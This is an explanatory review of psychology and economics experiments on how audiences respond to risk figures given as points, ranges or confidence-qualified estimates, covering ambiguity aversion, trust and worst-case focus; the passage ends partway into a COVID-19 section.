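# How audiences respond to point, range and confidence-qualified risk estimates

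## Points, ranges and confidence statements

Most published risk figures are estimates, and the people who produce them have to choose how much of their doubt to report. Some give a *point estimate*, which is a single number. Some give a *range*, which has a lower and an upper value, with or without a best estimate between them. Others attach a *confidence statement* about how well founded the number is. Psychologists and economists have tested how each form affects whether readers believe the figure, whether they trust the people behind it, how large they think the risk is and what they do about it.

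Take the chance that a certain dam fails within the next fifty years. An engineer could report it as:

- "5%"
- "5%, range 1 to 20%"
- "5%, low confidence"
- "experts' estimates run from 1 to 20%"

A point estimate such as "5%" gives readers a best guess but no idea how far off it could be. Many risk figures take this form. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) quotes a heart-risk calculator that puts a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke at 12.3%, with no mention of uncertainty.

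Adding "range 1 to 20%" bounds the error, so the true figure could be anywhere from a fifth of the best estimate to four times it. Readers still do not know how sure the engineer is of those bounds. "1 to 20%" could be a range meant to contain the truth nine times in ten or only half the time, and for the same estimate the first kind has to be much wider than the second.

A risk estimate for a dam stated as "5%, low confidence" gives no upper or lower bound. "Low confidence" describes the evidence, which may be weak because there are few records of similar dams or because the model is untested. Readers cannot tell whether the risk could plausibly be 2% or 30%. The word "confidence" is also ambiguous, with three distinct meanings in intelligence work.

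"Experts' estimates run from 1 to 20%" has the same endpoints as the range, but it gives no best estimate and attributes the spread to differences between the experts who assessed the dam, each of whom may have been quite sure of their own number. Van der Bles and colleagues list expert disagreement as a source of uncertainty alongside sampling variation, poor measurement and limited knowledge, and they leave open whether audiences react to it differently. Experiments on insurers address that question by separating *imprecision*, where experts agree on a range, from *conflict*, where each gives a precise number and the numbers differ. Decision makers sometimes replace the spread with a single number themselves. Barack Obama recalled that some intelligence officers put the chance of Osama bin Laden being in the compound at 30 or 40% and others at 80 or 90%. He ended the discussion by calling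 it 50–50.

### Direct and indirect uncertainty

A range expresses *direct uncertainty*, or uncertainty about the number itself, while a confidence statement expresses *indirect uncertainty*, or uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind the number. Van der Bles and colleagues, who drew this distinction, illustrate it with a criminal trial. A forensic scientist testifies that a DNA match is ten million times more probable if the accused left the sample than if a stranger did. That figure expresses direct uncertainty, while doubts about the database behind it or about contamination of the sample are indirect uncertainty.

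An estimate can have a narrow range even when the evidence behind it is weak. For example, statisticians can calculate how much a migration estimate would vary from one random sample to the next, so they include that variation in the published range. They often leave out error from unrepresentative samples or inaccurate answers, which is harder to quantify and may well be larger.

The distinction also doesn't depend on whether the uncertainty is expressed in numbers or words. "There is some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower" is an *unquantified caveat*. It is easily mistaken for a confidence statement, but it expresses direct uncertainty because it concerns the number. An experiment on such caveats is therefore only indirect evidence about labels such as "low confidence".

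Omitting indirect uncertainty can have large consequences. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as part of its case for war. The Butler Review, the official inquiry set up after investigators in Iraq found no active weapons, said the dossier did not convey clearly enough the intelligence committee's warnings about the limits of its evidence, and called this a serious weakness.

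### Trust in the number and trust in the source

Researchers measure trust by asking people to rate a number, its source, or both. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, measured *trust in the number* by asking people how reliable, accurate and trustworthy they thought a number was, each on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"), and averaging the three answers. They measured *trust in the source* by asking, on the same scale, how trustworthy "the people responsible for producing this number" were.

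A range should lower trust in a number if readers had assumed the number was more precise. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, give the statistical reason: the more an estimate could vary, the less informative its central value is. Someone who hears that the dam's 5% could be 20% should rely on the 5% less than before. On this view, a modest fall in trust in the number is a sign that readers have understood. But a sceptic who had assumed that the 5% was a guess, and could as well be 50%, learns from the range that the engineer's estimate is more precise than that, and should trust the number more.

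A wide range need not reduce trust in its source, because an honest and competent engineer with limited records would report one. Admitting uncertainty may even increase trust by showing openness. But trustworthiness includes both honesty and competence, and a range can affect people's judgments of the two differently. Earlier work by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, reviewed by van der Bles and colleagues, found that some people took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while others took them as a sign of the opposite. An unchanged average may therefore hide gains in trust among some people and losses among others.

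How readers judge an estimate depends largely on how much precision they think is possible. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews evidence that people judge a wide range differently depending on what it describes. A wide range for the price of a flight suggests that the speaker knows the market, since fares vary, while a wide range for the distance to the destination suggests that the speaker has not looked it up. Teigen also describes an early experiment of his own in which participants found a precise estimate more believable than a vaguer one, but other participants, when asked which of the two they would be more sceptical about, also picked the precise one. Some readers will think an engineer ought to know a dam's failure risk precisely, and others will think nobody could.

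### Ellsberg's urns

A reader can trust both the number and its source and still act differently on a range than on a point estimate. The reason may be *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known probabilities over unknown (*ambiguous*) ones, other things being equal. Unlike trust, ambiguity aversion concerns what people want rather than what they believe. Both differ from *dismissal*, in which a reader ignores the estimate.

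*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the standard demonstration of ambiguity aversion. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and another holds 50 of each. A player bets on a colour and wins $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most people prefer to draw from the urn with the known mix, whether they are betting on red or black.

Those two choices conflict with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. Under this theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. The prize is always $100, so only the probability of winning can matter. Someone who prefers the known urn for both colors must therefore judge that red and black each have a probability below one half in the unknown urn. But every ball is red or black, so the two probabilities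 must add up to one.

Ellsberg's other urn, which Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describe as the more often cited, is closer to a published risk range. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is exactly 1/3, while the chance of black is somewhere from 0 to 2/3, a range whose midpoint is also 1/3. People typically prefer to bet on red rather than black, but they also prefer "black or yellow", where the chance is exactly 2/3, to "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is likelier than black and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both. Ellsberg thought this behaviour was "deliberate and orderly" rather than careless.

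Even in an urn experiment, a player may suspect the experimenter of stocking the urn with losing balls. To prevent this, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, let each participant choose the winning colour before hearing anything about the task. People reading a range published by a government agency have no equivalent safeguard.

### A weighting model

Economists often describe a person's response to a range by the known probability that the person would treat as equivalent to it. In the simplest model this effective probability is a weighted mix of the two ends:

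effective probability = *a* × upper end + (1 − *a*) × lower end

*Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, 2026) uses this model for the chance of winning a prize, where the lower end of the range is the bad one and aversion puts the weight there. For the chance of a loss, the upper end is the bad one, so here a larger *a* means more aversion. With a range of 5 to 15% and an *a* of 0.7, the effective probability is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12%, two points above the midpoint of 10%. A person with this *a* treats the range as a known risk of 12% and should be willing to pay as much to remove it. The two extra points are the width of the range multiplied by (*a* − 0.5), so widening the range to 0 to 20% around the same midpoint doubles them and raises the effective probability to 14%.

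The formula does not include a best estimate, which makes it awkward to apply to a risk worded "5%, range 1 to 20%". With *a* at 0.7, the effective probability is 14.3%, almost three times the best estimate. Ellsberg proposed a rule that weights the best estimate by the reader's confidence in it and gives the remaining weight to the worst case. A reader whose confidence is 0.7 gets 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5%, and one whose confidence is 0.4 gets 14%. Under this rule, a statement of low confidence can raise the effective risk even when the range stays the same. If no range is given, as in "5%, low confidence", readers have to supply their own worst case.

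Distrust and dismissal instead affect how much weight readers give the published figure relative to their earlier belief. If readers who thought the risk was 1% see a range of 5 to 15%, those who trust it fully and take its midpoint move to 10%. Those who give the midpoint half weight move to 5.5%, and those who dismiss it stay at 1%. Ambiguity-averse readers who trust the range move to 12%. The same range can therefore make one person more cautious and another less, and a researcher who looks only at the average might conclude that the range had no effect. If the readers had started at 30%, distrust and dismissal would have left their perceived risk higher than full trust would.

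Behaviour alone does not always reveal which response produced it. Somebody who treats 5 to 15% as 12% may have an *a* of 0.7, or may have no aversion but believe that official figures tend to be too low and that the true range is 9 to 15%. Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that a single equivalent probability cannot separate belief from attitude in this model, and that asking about the opposite event as well does not help. They instead have people match the event to an urn for which they know only the minimum number of balls of each colour, so that the same attitude applies to both the event and the urn and cancels out.

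The value 0.7 is only an illustration, and no single value would fit everybody or every kind of risk. Kocher and colleagues describe a fourfold pattern in earlier experiments. People tend to avoid ambiguity when a gain is moderately likely, as in Ellsberg's urns, or a loss is unlikely. They tend to seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is moderately likely. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found the same pattern with bets on stock indices.

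Published risks most resemble a small chance of a loss, where the evidence is less consistent than the pattern suggests. Kocher and colleagues had 501 people choose between bags of coloured chips with known and unknown mixes. Of the 73 who faced a 10% chance of losing €20, 63% chose the unknown bag, which is ambiguity seeking. In the four groups facing a pure gain or a pure loss, between 63% and 78% of participants were close to neutral. The expected aversion to unlikely, ambiguous losses appeared only after the researchers excluded the near-neutral participants, which left 25 people in the group facing the 10% chance of loss.

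### How the experiments work

Most studies of risk wording share one design. Researchers write several versions of a short text that differ only in how they express uncertainty, and they randomly assign each participant to a version. A control group reads the plain figure. Random assignment should make the groups alike in age, politics and prior trust, apart from chance differences, so a difference in their average ratings that is too large to be chance must come from the wording. Participants usually see only one version, which prevents them from comparing wordings and guessing what the study is about. However, it also removes the comparison that a minister with two briefings would make.

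In the first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global temperature. The control text on unemployment gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Another version added "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and another added that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated how uncertain the number seemed. Across the three topics, the average uncertainty rating was 4.14 in the control group, 4.78 with the range and 5.82 with the caveat.

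Whether a gap of 0.64 points is large depends on how much individual answers vary. The *effect size*, *d*, is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual answers. Here the spread was about 1.4 points, so *d* was 0.45 for the range and 1.17 for the caveat. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader from the higher-scoring group outscores one from the other group about 56% of the time when *d* is 0.2, 71% when it is 0.8 and 80% when it is 1.17. If the wording made no difference, the figure would be 50%. Effect size is separate from statistical significance, which concerns whether chance could plausibly have produced the gap. In a survey of ten thousand people split between two wordings, a *d* of 0.05 would usually be statistically significant, but hardly anybody looking at the two sets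 of answers could tell them apart.

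## Cancer risks given as a number or a range

In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advised its staff to describe the uncertainties in their risk assessments, and predicted that this would raise public confidence in its science. A 1988 manual on risk communication had already warned that people suspect uncertainty anyway and lose trust in an agency that doesn't disclose it. In *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, Johnson and Slovic (1994) found only one earlier study that tested such predictions. In that study, a written caution about uncertainty had no significant effect on people's concern about a hazardous waste site. Johnson and Slovic ran three experiments and two focus groups in Eugene, Oregon, with EPA funding.

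### The butydin stories

Johnson and Slovic had participants read a mock newspaper article about "butydin", a fictional chemical from an abandoned waste site. They invented it so that participants would have no existing opinions about it, as they might about a notorious chemical such as dioxin. The article gave the EPA's estimate of the added cancer risk and, for comparison, an American's risk of cancer from all causes, about one in four.

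In the first experiment, in May 1993, researchers recruited 272 people through the University of Oregon newspaper and gave each of them one of 16 articles. Half the articles were about butydin and half were about a natural radioactive gas in homes; both hazards were invented. The estimated cancer risk was either one in a thousand or one in a million. A quarter of the articles gave only that estimate. The rest also gave one of three lower limits for the true risk: 10% of the estimate, 0.1% of it, or zero. None of the articles allowed for a risk above the estimate.

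The uncertainty wording had no significant effect on perceived risk or trust. Participants did respond to other features of the articles, rating the natural gas as less risky than the chemical and the EPA as more honest when its estimate was one in a thousand rather than one in a million. But many missed the difference between a point estimate and a range. Although they could look back at the article while answering, 16% said the government had not stated the risk. Among the rest, 58.5% of those whose article contained only a point estimate said it contained a range. Johnson and Slovic later suspected that some readers had taken the estimate and the "one in four" comparison as the two ends of a range.

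In August they tried a simpler contrast with 180 people. All the articles were about butydin, and half had an extra paragraph in which the true risk ran from zero to ten times the estimate. If the estimate was one in a thousand, for instance, the range was zero to one in a hundred. Half the articles, with or without a range, also had a graphic showing the numbers. Many readers were still confused. Of those who noticed that the government had stated a risk, 48% of the point readers reported a range and 20% of the range readers reported a single number. Only 92 of the 180 people answered both questions correctly, and their reactions differed as follows:

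| | Point readers (36) | Range readers (56) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the information uncertain | 28% | 54% |
| Rated the risk high | 14% | 34% |
| Were somewhat or very worried | 58% | 73% |

These figures are only weak evidence that the range caused the differences. Johnson and Slovic assigned the articles at random, but they then dropped the half of participants who failed a check on how they had read the article, and more point readers than range readers failed. To pass, a point reader had to avoid mistaking the one-in-four comparison for part of a range. Those who passed may have been more careful readers than the range group, or more comfortable with numbers, and perhaps less easily worried.

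The groups are also small. In one, 19 of 56 people gave high risk ratings, compared with 5 of 36 in the other. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap in worry of 15 percentage points or more about one time in seven. Johnson and Slovic report the worry gap as significant, probably because they compared ratings on the full scale rather than these percentages. Most participants were young and had been to college, so they were not typical of the public.

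The midpoint of the range, zero to one in a hundred, was also higher than the point estimate. It was one in 200, five times as high. Someone who averaged the two ends would therefore see a higher risk than someone who read the point estimate, even without disliking ambiguity. It is unclear how many readers did this, because the numbers had little influence in general. Across all 180 people, a thousandfold increase in the estimate raised the average risk rating only from 3.16 to 4.07 on a seven-point scale.

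In December Johnson and Slovic tried to strengthen the effect. They set the story in Eugene itself and added the number of extra cancer cases expected among the city's roughly 100,000 residents. Readers given a range were also told that scientists had to extrapolate from animals to humans and that such uncertainty is typical of science. Among 217 new participants, the range had no significant effect on how honest or competent people found the EPA. Among the 135 who had read the article correctly, those given a range perceived a higher risk but were not more worried. Because only range readers got the explanation, it may have offset any effect of the range alone on trust.

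People's existing views predicted most of the December answers much better than the wording did. For example, those who thought their area had serious environmental health problems saw butydin as riskier and the EPA as less honest. In *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, Johnson and Slovic (1995) therefore concluded that general attitudes to risk mattered more than how uncertainty was presented.

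One of those attitudes was the belief that good science typically has a range of uncertainty around its best estimate. Readers given a range who agreed with this were less concerned by the EPA's discussion of uncertainty (a correlation of −0.34) and less inclined to see it as a sign of incompetence (−0.25). These correlations are modest, and people who trust scientists in general might answer all such questions favourably.

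### Honest but incompetent

The focus groups met in October, between the August and December experiments. Thirteen young, well-educated residents of Eugene read the one-in-a-thousand article first with the point estimate and then with the range, so they could compare the two, unlike the experimental participants. Somewhat more than half were more concerned by the range.

Many participants focused on the figure of one in a hundred. One dismissed the lower end because "they wouldn't have reported it if there was zero risk". That participant was drawing on the article's existence rather than its numbers, which is sensible if newspapers rarely report on harmless chemicals. But a participant also pointed out that people who would rather not worry could find plenty of support for that in the range, which included zero. Someone else wondered whether the range came from the EPA or from a reporter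 or critic attacking the EPA's estimate.

Most participants thought giving a range was more honest. One had always assumed "vast uncertainty", even behind figures that officials presented as fact, and found it encouraging to see a range in print. However, several people thought the same range showed that the EPA "doesn't have a clue", and one said that anybody could have guessed a risk between zero and one in a hundred. Another called the agency "the honest imbeciles". Others doubted its honesty. One suspected that officials would emphasize the risk if they had money for a clean-up and mention zero if they did not.

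The August questionnaire also asked about honesty and competence. Of the 56 people who recognised the range, 66% agreed that the discussion of how much the risk might vary made the agency seem more honest, and 29% disagreed. Fewer (34%) agreed that it made the agency seem less competent, and 59% disagreed. About 71% said that it would have made them more concerned if they had lived in the town.

Those answers show how people thought the range had affected their opinions, which may differ from how it actually did. Johnson and Slovic found no obvious difference between range readers and point readers in how honest or trustworthy they rated the information in the article. They mention an effect on the agency's perceived honesty in the full sample of 180, but give no figures for it. We also can't tell from the percentages how many people found the agency honest but incompetent, because anywhere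 from none to all of the 34% who saw less competence could be among the 66% who saw more honesty.

Johnson later sorted participants in several of these studies by their judgements of both honesty and competence. According to van der Bles and colleagues, between 25% and 49% of participants, depending on the study, saw the range as a sign of both, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of neither. The rest had mixed opinions or none.

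Johnson and Slovic also gave a longer questionnaire to another 280 Eugene residents, most of them students. The risk was one in a million, but could be as low as zero or as high as ten in a million. This time equal numbers agreed and disagreed that the range made the government seem more honest. About a third thought it made the government seem less competent, and about 40% did not believe the government was telling the truth.

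*Public Response to Uncertainty in Environmental Risk Estimates* (Johnson and Slovic, 2003) reports that about half of the participants agreed with a statement that they would believe the highest number was the correct one. Yet only 14% put the community's risk at or above the upper end when asked to estimate it themselves, so agreement with the statement probably overstates how many people discard the rest of a range. Still, participants had a reason to expect a higher risk, since half of them agreed that the government announces an environmental problem only when the risk is high. When told that most scientists think a risk is low but a few think it is higher, most participants also assumed the worst and doubted the majority.

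In *Further Notes on Public Response to Uncertainty in Risks and Science*, Johnson (2003) surveyed people in central New Jersey who lived within a mile of at least one factory. He mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of them in 2000, and 213 replied, a response rate of 46%. Their median age was 49, compared with 20 in the Oregon studies of students in Eugene, and fewer had been to college. In his scenario, industry experts put the added cancer risk at one in a million and said that it could be as low as one in ten million or as high as one in a hundred thousand.

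Although the upper end of the range was low by professional standards, 87% said they would be very concerned about living near the plant. All respondents read the same scenario with a range, so a point estimate might have worried them just as much. The largest group again saw the range as both honest and competent, but this group was smaller than in Oregon, and 46% answered "don't know" about honesty, competence or both.

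Johnson also asked why the industry's experts had given a range. Forty-four percent said the experts did not know the true risk, and 32% suspected deception, usually an attempt to make the risk look lower. Another 9% thought the experts were protecting themselves from blame. Only 15% gave the explanation a risk assessor would give, which is that there were problems with the data or analysis, such as varied exposure or too many variables. People's opinions of the range also correlated with their opinions of local industry, so their view of the source may have influenced their view of the range at least as much as the reverse.

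These findings don't support the EPA's prediction that describing uncertainty would raise public confidence, but they don't show a collapse of trust either. Johnson and Slovic still objected when Congress considered bills that would have required the EPA to publish detailed accounts of uncertainty, alternative models and comparisons with other risks. In *"Improving" Risk Communication and Risk Management*, they complained that nobody had shown this would inform the public or reduce conflict. They wanted the agency to test ways of presenting technical information first, not to withhold it.

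### A personal risk of colon cancer

The butydin estimate applied to a whole town, but doctors and online calculators also give people estimates of their own risk. Paul Han, a physician and researcher, and his colleagues held focus groups with 48 American adults. Most found a personal colon cancer risk of "somewhere between 5% and 13%" more worrying than a risk of "9%". Others found the range less worrying or saw no difference.

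Han, Klein and colleagues (2011), in *Communication of uncertainty regarding individualized cancer risk estimates*, then tested the two wordings in a web experiment with 240 adults aged 40 or over. The participants imagined that the estimate was their own. Some saw the point estimate of 9% and others saw the range of 5 to 13%, either in text or on a bar running from 0 to 100%. The range was centred on 9%, so, like the butydin range, it added uncertainty without moving the centre of the estimate. Participants who saw the range did not also see the point estimate, so they were given no best guess.

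The range raised both worry and perceived risk in text, but lowered both on the bar, according to van der Bles and colleagues. This may be because 5 to 13% looks small beside the empty space up to 100%. The range worried people more if they were pessimists, while strong optimists were less worried by the range than by the point estimate.

A second experiment, with 135 people, used fuller descriptions and pictures of the uncertainty. The textual and visual versions had similar effects, so the contrast in the first experiment may depend on the particular graphic. Han and colleagues also told participants how their risk compared with other people's, and this influenced perceived risk less when the estimate was a range. People who do not know where their risk falls between 5% and 13% may find it harder to tell whether it is above or below average.

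*Investigating the psychological impact of communicating epistemic uncertainty* (2024) reports a partial replication with 239 Dutch adults aged 45 or over, using the same risk estimates of 9% and 5 to 13%. Half of the participants entered an imaginary person's details into a risk calculator and received a "personal" risk. The other half read the same figures as the general risk of colon cancer. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that the range would increase perceived risk and worry.

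Overall, the range raised neither perceived risk nor worry. Among people given a personal estimate, it raised perceived risk, and the increase in worry fell just short of statistical significance. It had no effect among people given a general estimate. Personal relevance probably doesn't explain the difference, because participants rated the calculator's figure as only slightly more relevant to themselves than the general one (2.85 against 2.59 on a five-point scale), and that gap could be due to chance. All participants saw the numbers on a line as well as in text, which may have weakened the effect, given what Han and colleagues found. The range did not make the estimate less credible in either group, so distrust is unlikely to explain the higher perceived risk.

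### Ambiguity aversion and the worst case

Han and colleagues describe the extra worry as ambiguity aversion, but it could also come from a change in belief. People who worry more about a risk of 5 to 13% than about a risk of 9% may dislike not knowing their risk, or they may have concluded that it is probably closer to 13%. Ratings of worry and perceived risk cannot distinguish between these explanations. The butydin readers, when describing their reasoning, talked about which number to believe, which suggests the second explanation.

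In a better test, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991, *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*) recruited 646 people at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina. Participants imagined having to move to one of two areas that differed only in the risk of a disease linked to pollution. For Area A, they saw risk estimates from two studies, such as 110 and 240 cases of nerve disease per million. Area B had a single known risk, which a computer program changed until the participant found the two areas equally attractive. This final risk for Area B is the effective probability in the weighting model. In the example above, it would be 175 per million for anyone who gave both studies equal weight.

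When the studies had found 150 and 200 cases per million, the median answer was 175, the midpoint, and the average was 178. Widening the results to 110 and 240 raised the median to 180 and the average to 191. In the weighting model, an average of 191 corresponds to a weight of about 0.62 on the upper end.

But hardly anyone in the group of 58 may have had that weight. Thirteen of them answered 240, as if the more alarming study of Area A were right. The other 45 averaged about 177. Most people were close to neutral towards ambiguity, and the 13 who gave the worst figure accounted for almost all of the apparent aversion.

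The order of the studies affected people's answers, which is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of ambiguity. Another 29 people saw the same two results with 240 first and 110 second. Their average answer was 170, slightly below the midpoint. One answered 240, while four answered 110. People seem to give extra weight to whichever number they read last, even when nothing suggests that it is newer. Published ranges usually end with the higher number, as both the butydin range and "5% to 13%" did, so people may focus on the upper end partly because they read it last.

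Viscusi and colleagues also varied where the average lay within the range. In a scenario about fatal lymph cancer, every participant learned that the studies averaged 130 cases per million, but some were told that the results ranged from 105 to 135 and others from 125 to 155. Both ranges were 30 cases wide, so an aversion to width alone should have raised both groups' answers equally. The 105-to-135 group's answers averaged 130.4, so the low lower end had not pulled them down, whereas the high upper end pulled the 125-to-155 group's answers significantly higher. Viscusi and colleagues concluded that people feared the worst case more than they disliked the spread.

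Even so, readers do not always ignore the lower end, and adding it can reassure people who would otherwise see only the worst case. In one experiment in *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification*, people read about childhood leukaemia and power lines and saw either the highest estimate of the number of cases or both the lowest and the highest. In one pair of texts, the average risk rating was about the same for the range (3.69) and for its upper end alone (3.56). In another pair, readers who saw the range rated the risk lower, at 3.44 against 4.25.

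On balance, attention to the worst case explains these results better than ambiguity aversion does. It fits the butydin readers' accounts and the cluster of answers at 240. It may also explain why optimism made a difference among Han and colleagues' participants, if optimists expect to fall near the lower end of the range and pessimists near the upper end. The evidence for this is weakest in the colon cancer experiments, because nobody there made a choice or said which figure they believed.

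Agencies face a difficult choice about how wide a range to publish if some readers will focus on one end regardless. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) describe the options for the European Food Safety Authority in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. A range that leaves out only the most extreme 1% at each end is more transparent, but it gives those readers a very high number to focus on. Publishing only the middle half of the plausible values gives less extreme ends but leaves the agency open to criticism for hiding the higher values.

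## News statistics and COVID-19 figures

The butydin articles confused about half their readers, so Johnson and Slovic could not cleanly test the effect of a range. Van der Bles and colleagues used shorter texts and more familiar numbers. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with another 1,531, all in a British setting. Their readers coped better. In one experiment, 54% of participants recalled the exact number they had just read, and another 30% gave a sensible approximation.

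Most of the numbers were official statistics, such as the count of unemployed people, rather than risks. A count has a true value that someone could in principle discover, unlike the chance that a dam will fail. The questions were also mainly about trust, and participants did not say how large they thought a risk was or what they would do about it.

### A range compared with a caveat

In the first experiment, the unemployment text gave the estimate of 1,484,000 alone, with a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or with an unquantified caveat ("there is some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower"). Reactions did not differ meaningfully between unemployment, tigers and global temperature, so these averages combine all three topics:

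| | Point estimate | Range | Unquantified caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number (1 to 7) | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the source (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The caveat lowered trust in the number by one point (*d* = 0.75) and trust in the source by about a third of a point (*d* = 0.28). The range did not change trust in the source. It lowered trust in the number by 0.21 points (*d* = 0.17), which was not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.43 to a rise of 0.01, so the range probably did reduce trust in the number a little.

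Van der Bles and colleagues got a more precise answer by pooling the four online experiments:

| Pooled effect (*d*), compared with the point estimate | Range | Unquantified caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

With the larger sample, the range had a statistically significant but still small effect on trust in the number. A randomly chosen reader of the point estimate would trust the number more than a randomly chosen reader of the range about 54% of the time, and more than a reader of the caveat about 65% of the time. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source.

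A fall this small may mean only that readers understood the range. But none of the five experiments showed the increased trust in the number or the source that the EPA had predicted.

### Wider ranges

The unemployment range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, and a wider one might have had a larger negative effect. The second experiment tested this with 877 new participants. Some saw the original range, others a range half as wide (1,448,500 to 1,519,500) or twice as wide (1,342,000 to 1,626,000). Others read that the figure could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower.

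The amount of uncertainty had little effect on trust and no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. Averaged over ranges and caveats, trust in the number was slightly higher with the smallest uncertainty than with the original amount (4.06 against 3.75), but trust with the largest uncertainty did not differ significantly from either. Trust in the source was 4.34 with the smallest uncertainty, 4.01 with the original and 4.23 with the largest. If people had been responding to the amount of uncertainty, trust should have been lowest with the largest amount, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

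Each participant saw only one version, and van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people could not tell whether a range of that size was large or small for an unemployment figure. This can't be the whole explanation, because people don't need a comparison to understand "a lot higher or lower", yet the amount of uncertainty did not matter significantly more when it was given in words than in numbers.

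Even the widest of these ranges extended less than 10% either side of the estimate. Few people's opinion of the economy would depend on whether 1.34 million or 1.63 million people were out of work. The top of the butydin range, by contrast, was ten times the estimate. We therefore can't conclude from this experiment that people generally don't care how wide a range is.

The third experiment included a much wider range. Its 1,200 participants read a short news article saying that unemployment had fallen by 116,000 over a year. One version gave the fall as "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)", or 85% either side of the estimate. Trust in the number was 0.10 points lower than with the plain figure, which was not a significant difference. However, the article also put total unemployment at 1.42 million, with its uncertainty in the same format, and the researchers averaged people's ratings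 of the two numbers. Readers may have objected to the wide range but still rated the total well.

This experiment also compared several ways of stating the same uncertainty. Trust in the number fell by about half a point when readers saw "116,000 (±99,000)", and by about the same amount when they saw only the range, "between 17,000 and 215,000". Giving the best estimate with both endpoints seemed to reduce trust less than either format, and van der Bles and colleagues recommend it.

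The evidence for the recommendation is weak. With about 150 people reading each version, the confidence interval for the recommended format's effect on trust ran from a fall of 0.56 points to a rise of 0.36, so it could have reduced trust as much as the other formats did. In the fourth experiment, the ± format did not significantly lower trust either.

Adding the word "estimated" did not change how uncertain people thought the number was, and neither did "around" in the fourth experiment. Many organisations use such words to signal that a figure is approximate, but readers seem not to notice them.

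### Migration statistics and the BBC website

People might react worse to uncertainty on a topic where they already distrust the figures. In their fourth experiment, van der Bles and colleagues tested this with an article about migration from the European Union (EU), shown to 1,050 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and region. The article said that 101,000 more people had come to the UK from the EU in 2017 than had left. Adding a range of 68,000 to 132,000 did not significantly lower trust in this number, but adding a caveat lowered it from 3.90 to 3.28. None of the versions affected trust in the civil servants responsible for the figures.

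Participants with favourable views of immigration trusted both the number and the civil servants more than other participants did, but participants' views on immigration did not significantly affect how they reacted to the uncertainty.

Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, predicted that people lose more trust in a source for admitting uncertainty when the evidence agrees with what they already believe. They report that the effect does depend on this agreement. This may still be compatible with the result from van der Bles and colleagues, who grouped people by their opinion of immigration, because the figure in their article did not clearly favour one side. The figure was the lowest since 2013, but it also meant that migration was still adding to the population.

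All these participants knew they were in a study, and most were paid to read the text. The fifth experiment therefore used a real article. On 15 October 2019, BBC News reported that UK unemployment had "unexpectedly" risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. The website randomly showed visitors one of three versions of the new figure:

- "3.9%"
- "an estimated 3.9%"
- "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)"

A link below the first paragraph led readers to a two-minute survey. About 1,700 people completed it over roughly 24 hours. The researchers excluded 163 of them because, for 49 minutes, an update to the story had shown the plain version to people assigned to the other two versions.

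Readers who saw the range rated the unemployment figure as slightly more uncertain than those who saw the plain number (3.56 against 3.31, *d* = 0.19). The range did not significantly affect readers' trust in the number or the journalist, or how trustworthy or competent they found the statisticians.

The respondents were not typical of the public. They had chosen to answer a university survey about labour statistics. About three quarters were men, and about three quarters had a degree. They already rated the statisticians' competence at 5.44 out of 7. The sample was too small to reliably detect an effect as small as the pooled −0.15, so the range may have lowered trust in the number as much here as it did online.

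The survey didn't ask about a more important uncertainty in the BBC article, which was whether unemployment had risen. The range of 3.7 to 4.1% includes the previous rate of 3.8%, so there may have been no increase. A careful reader could have trusted 3.9% as a reasonable estimate while doubting the article's main claim.

The BBC experiment also had no version with an unquantified caveat, since readers do not take "estimated" as one. The evidence that ranges and caveats have different effects comes entirely from participants in online surveys.

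### COVID-19 in twelve countries

Between March and May 2020, when readers had more reason than usual to care about a statistic, Kerr and colleagues included an experiment in surveys of 10,519 people in 12 countries across Europe, Asia, North America and Australia. All participants read that COVID-19 is generally mild, but that among people aged 70 to 80 "about 17% of those who catch it need hospital care". One group also read "range between 10% and 34%", which meant the true risk could be twice the estimate. Another group read that there was some uncertainty about the percentage, which could be somewhat higher or lower.

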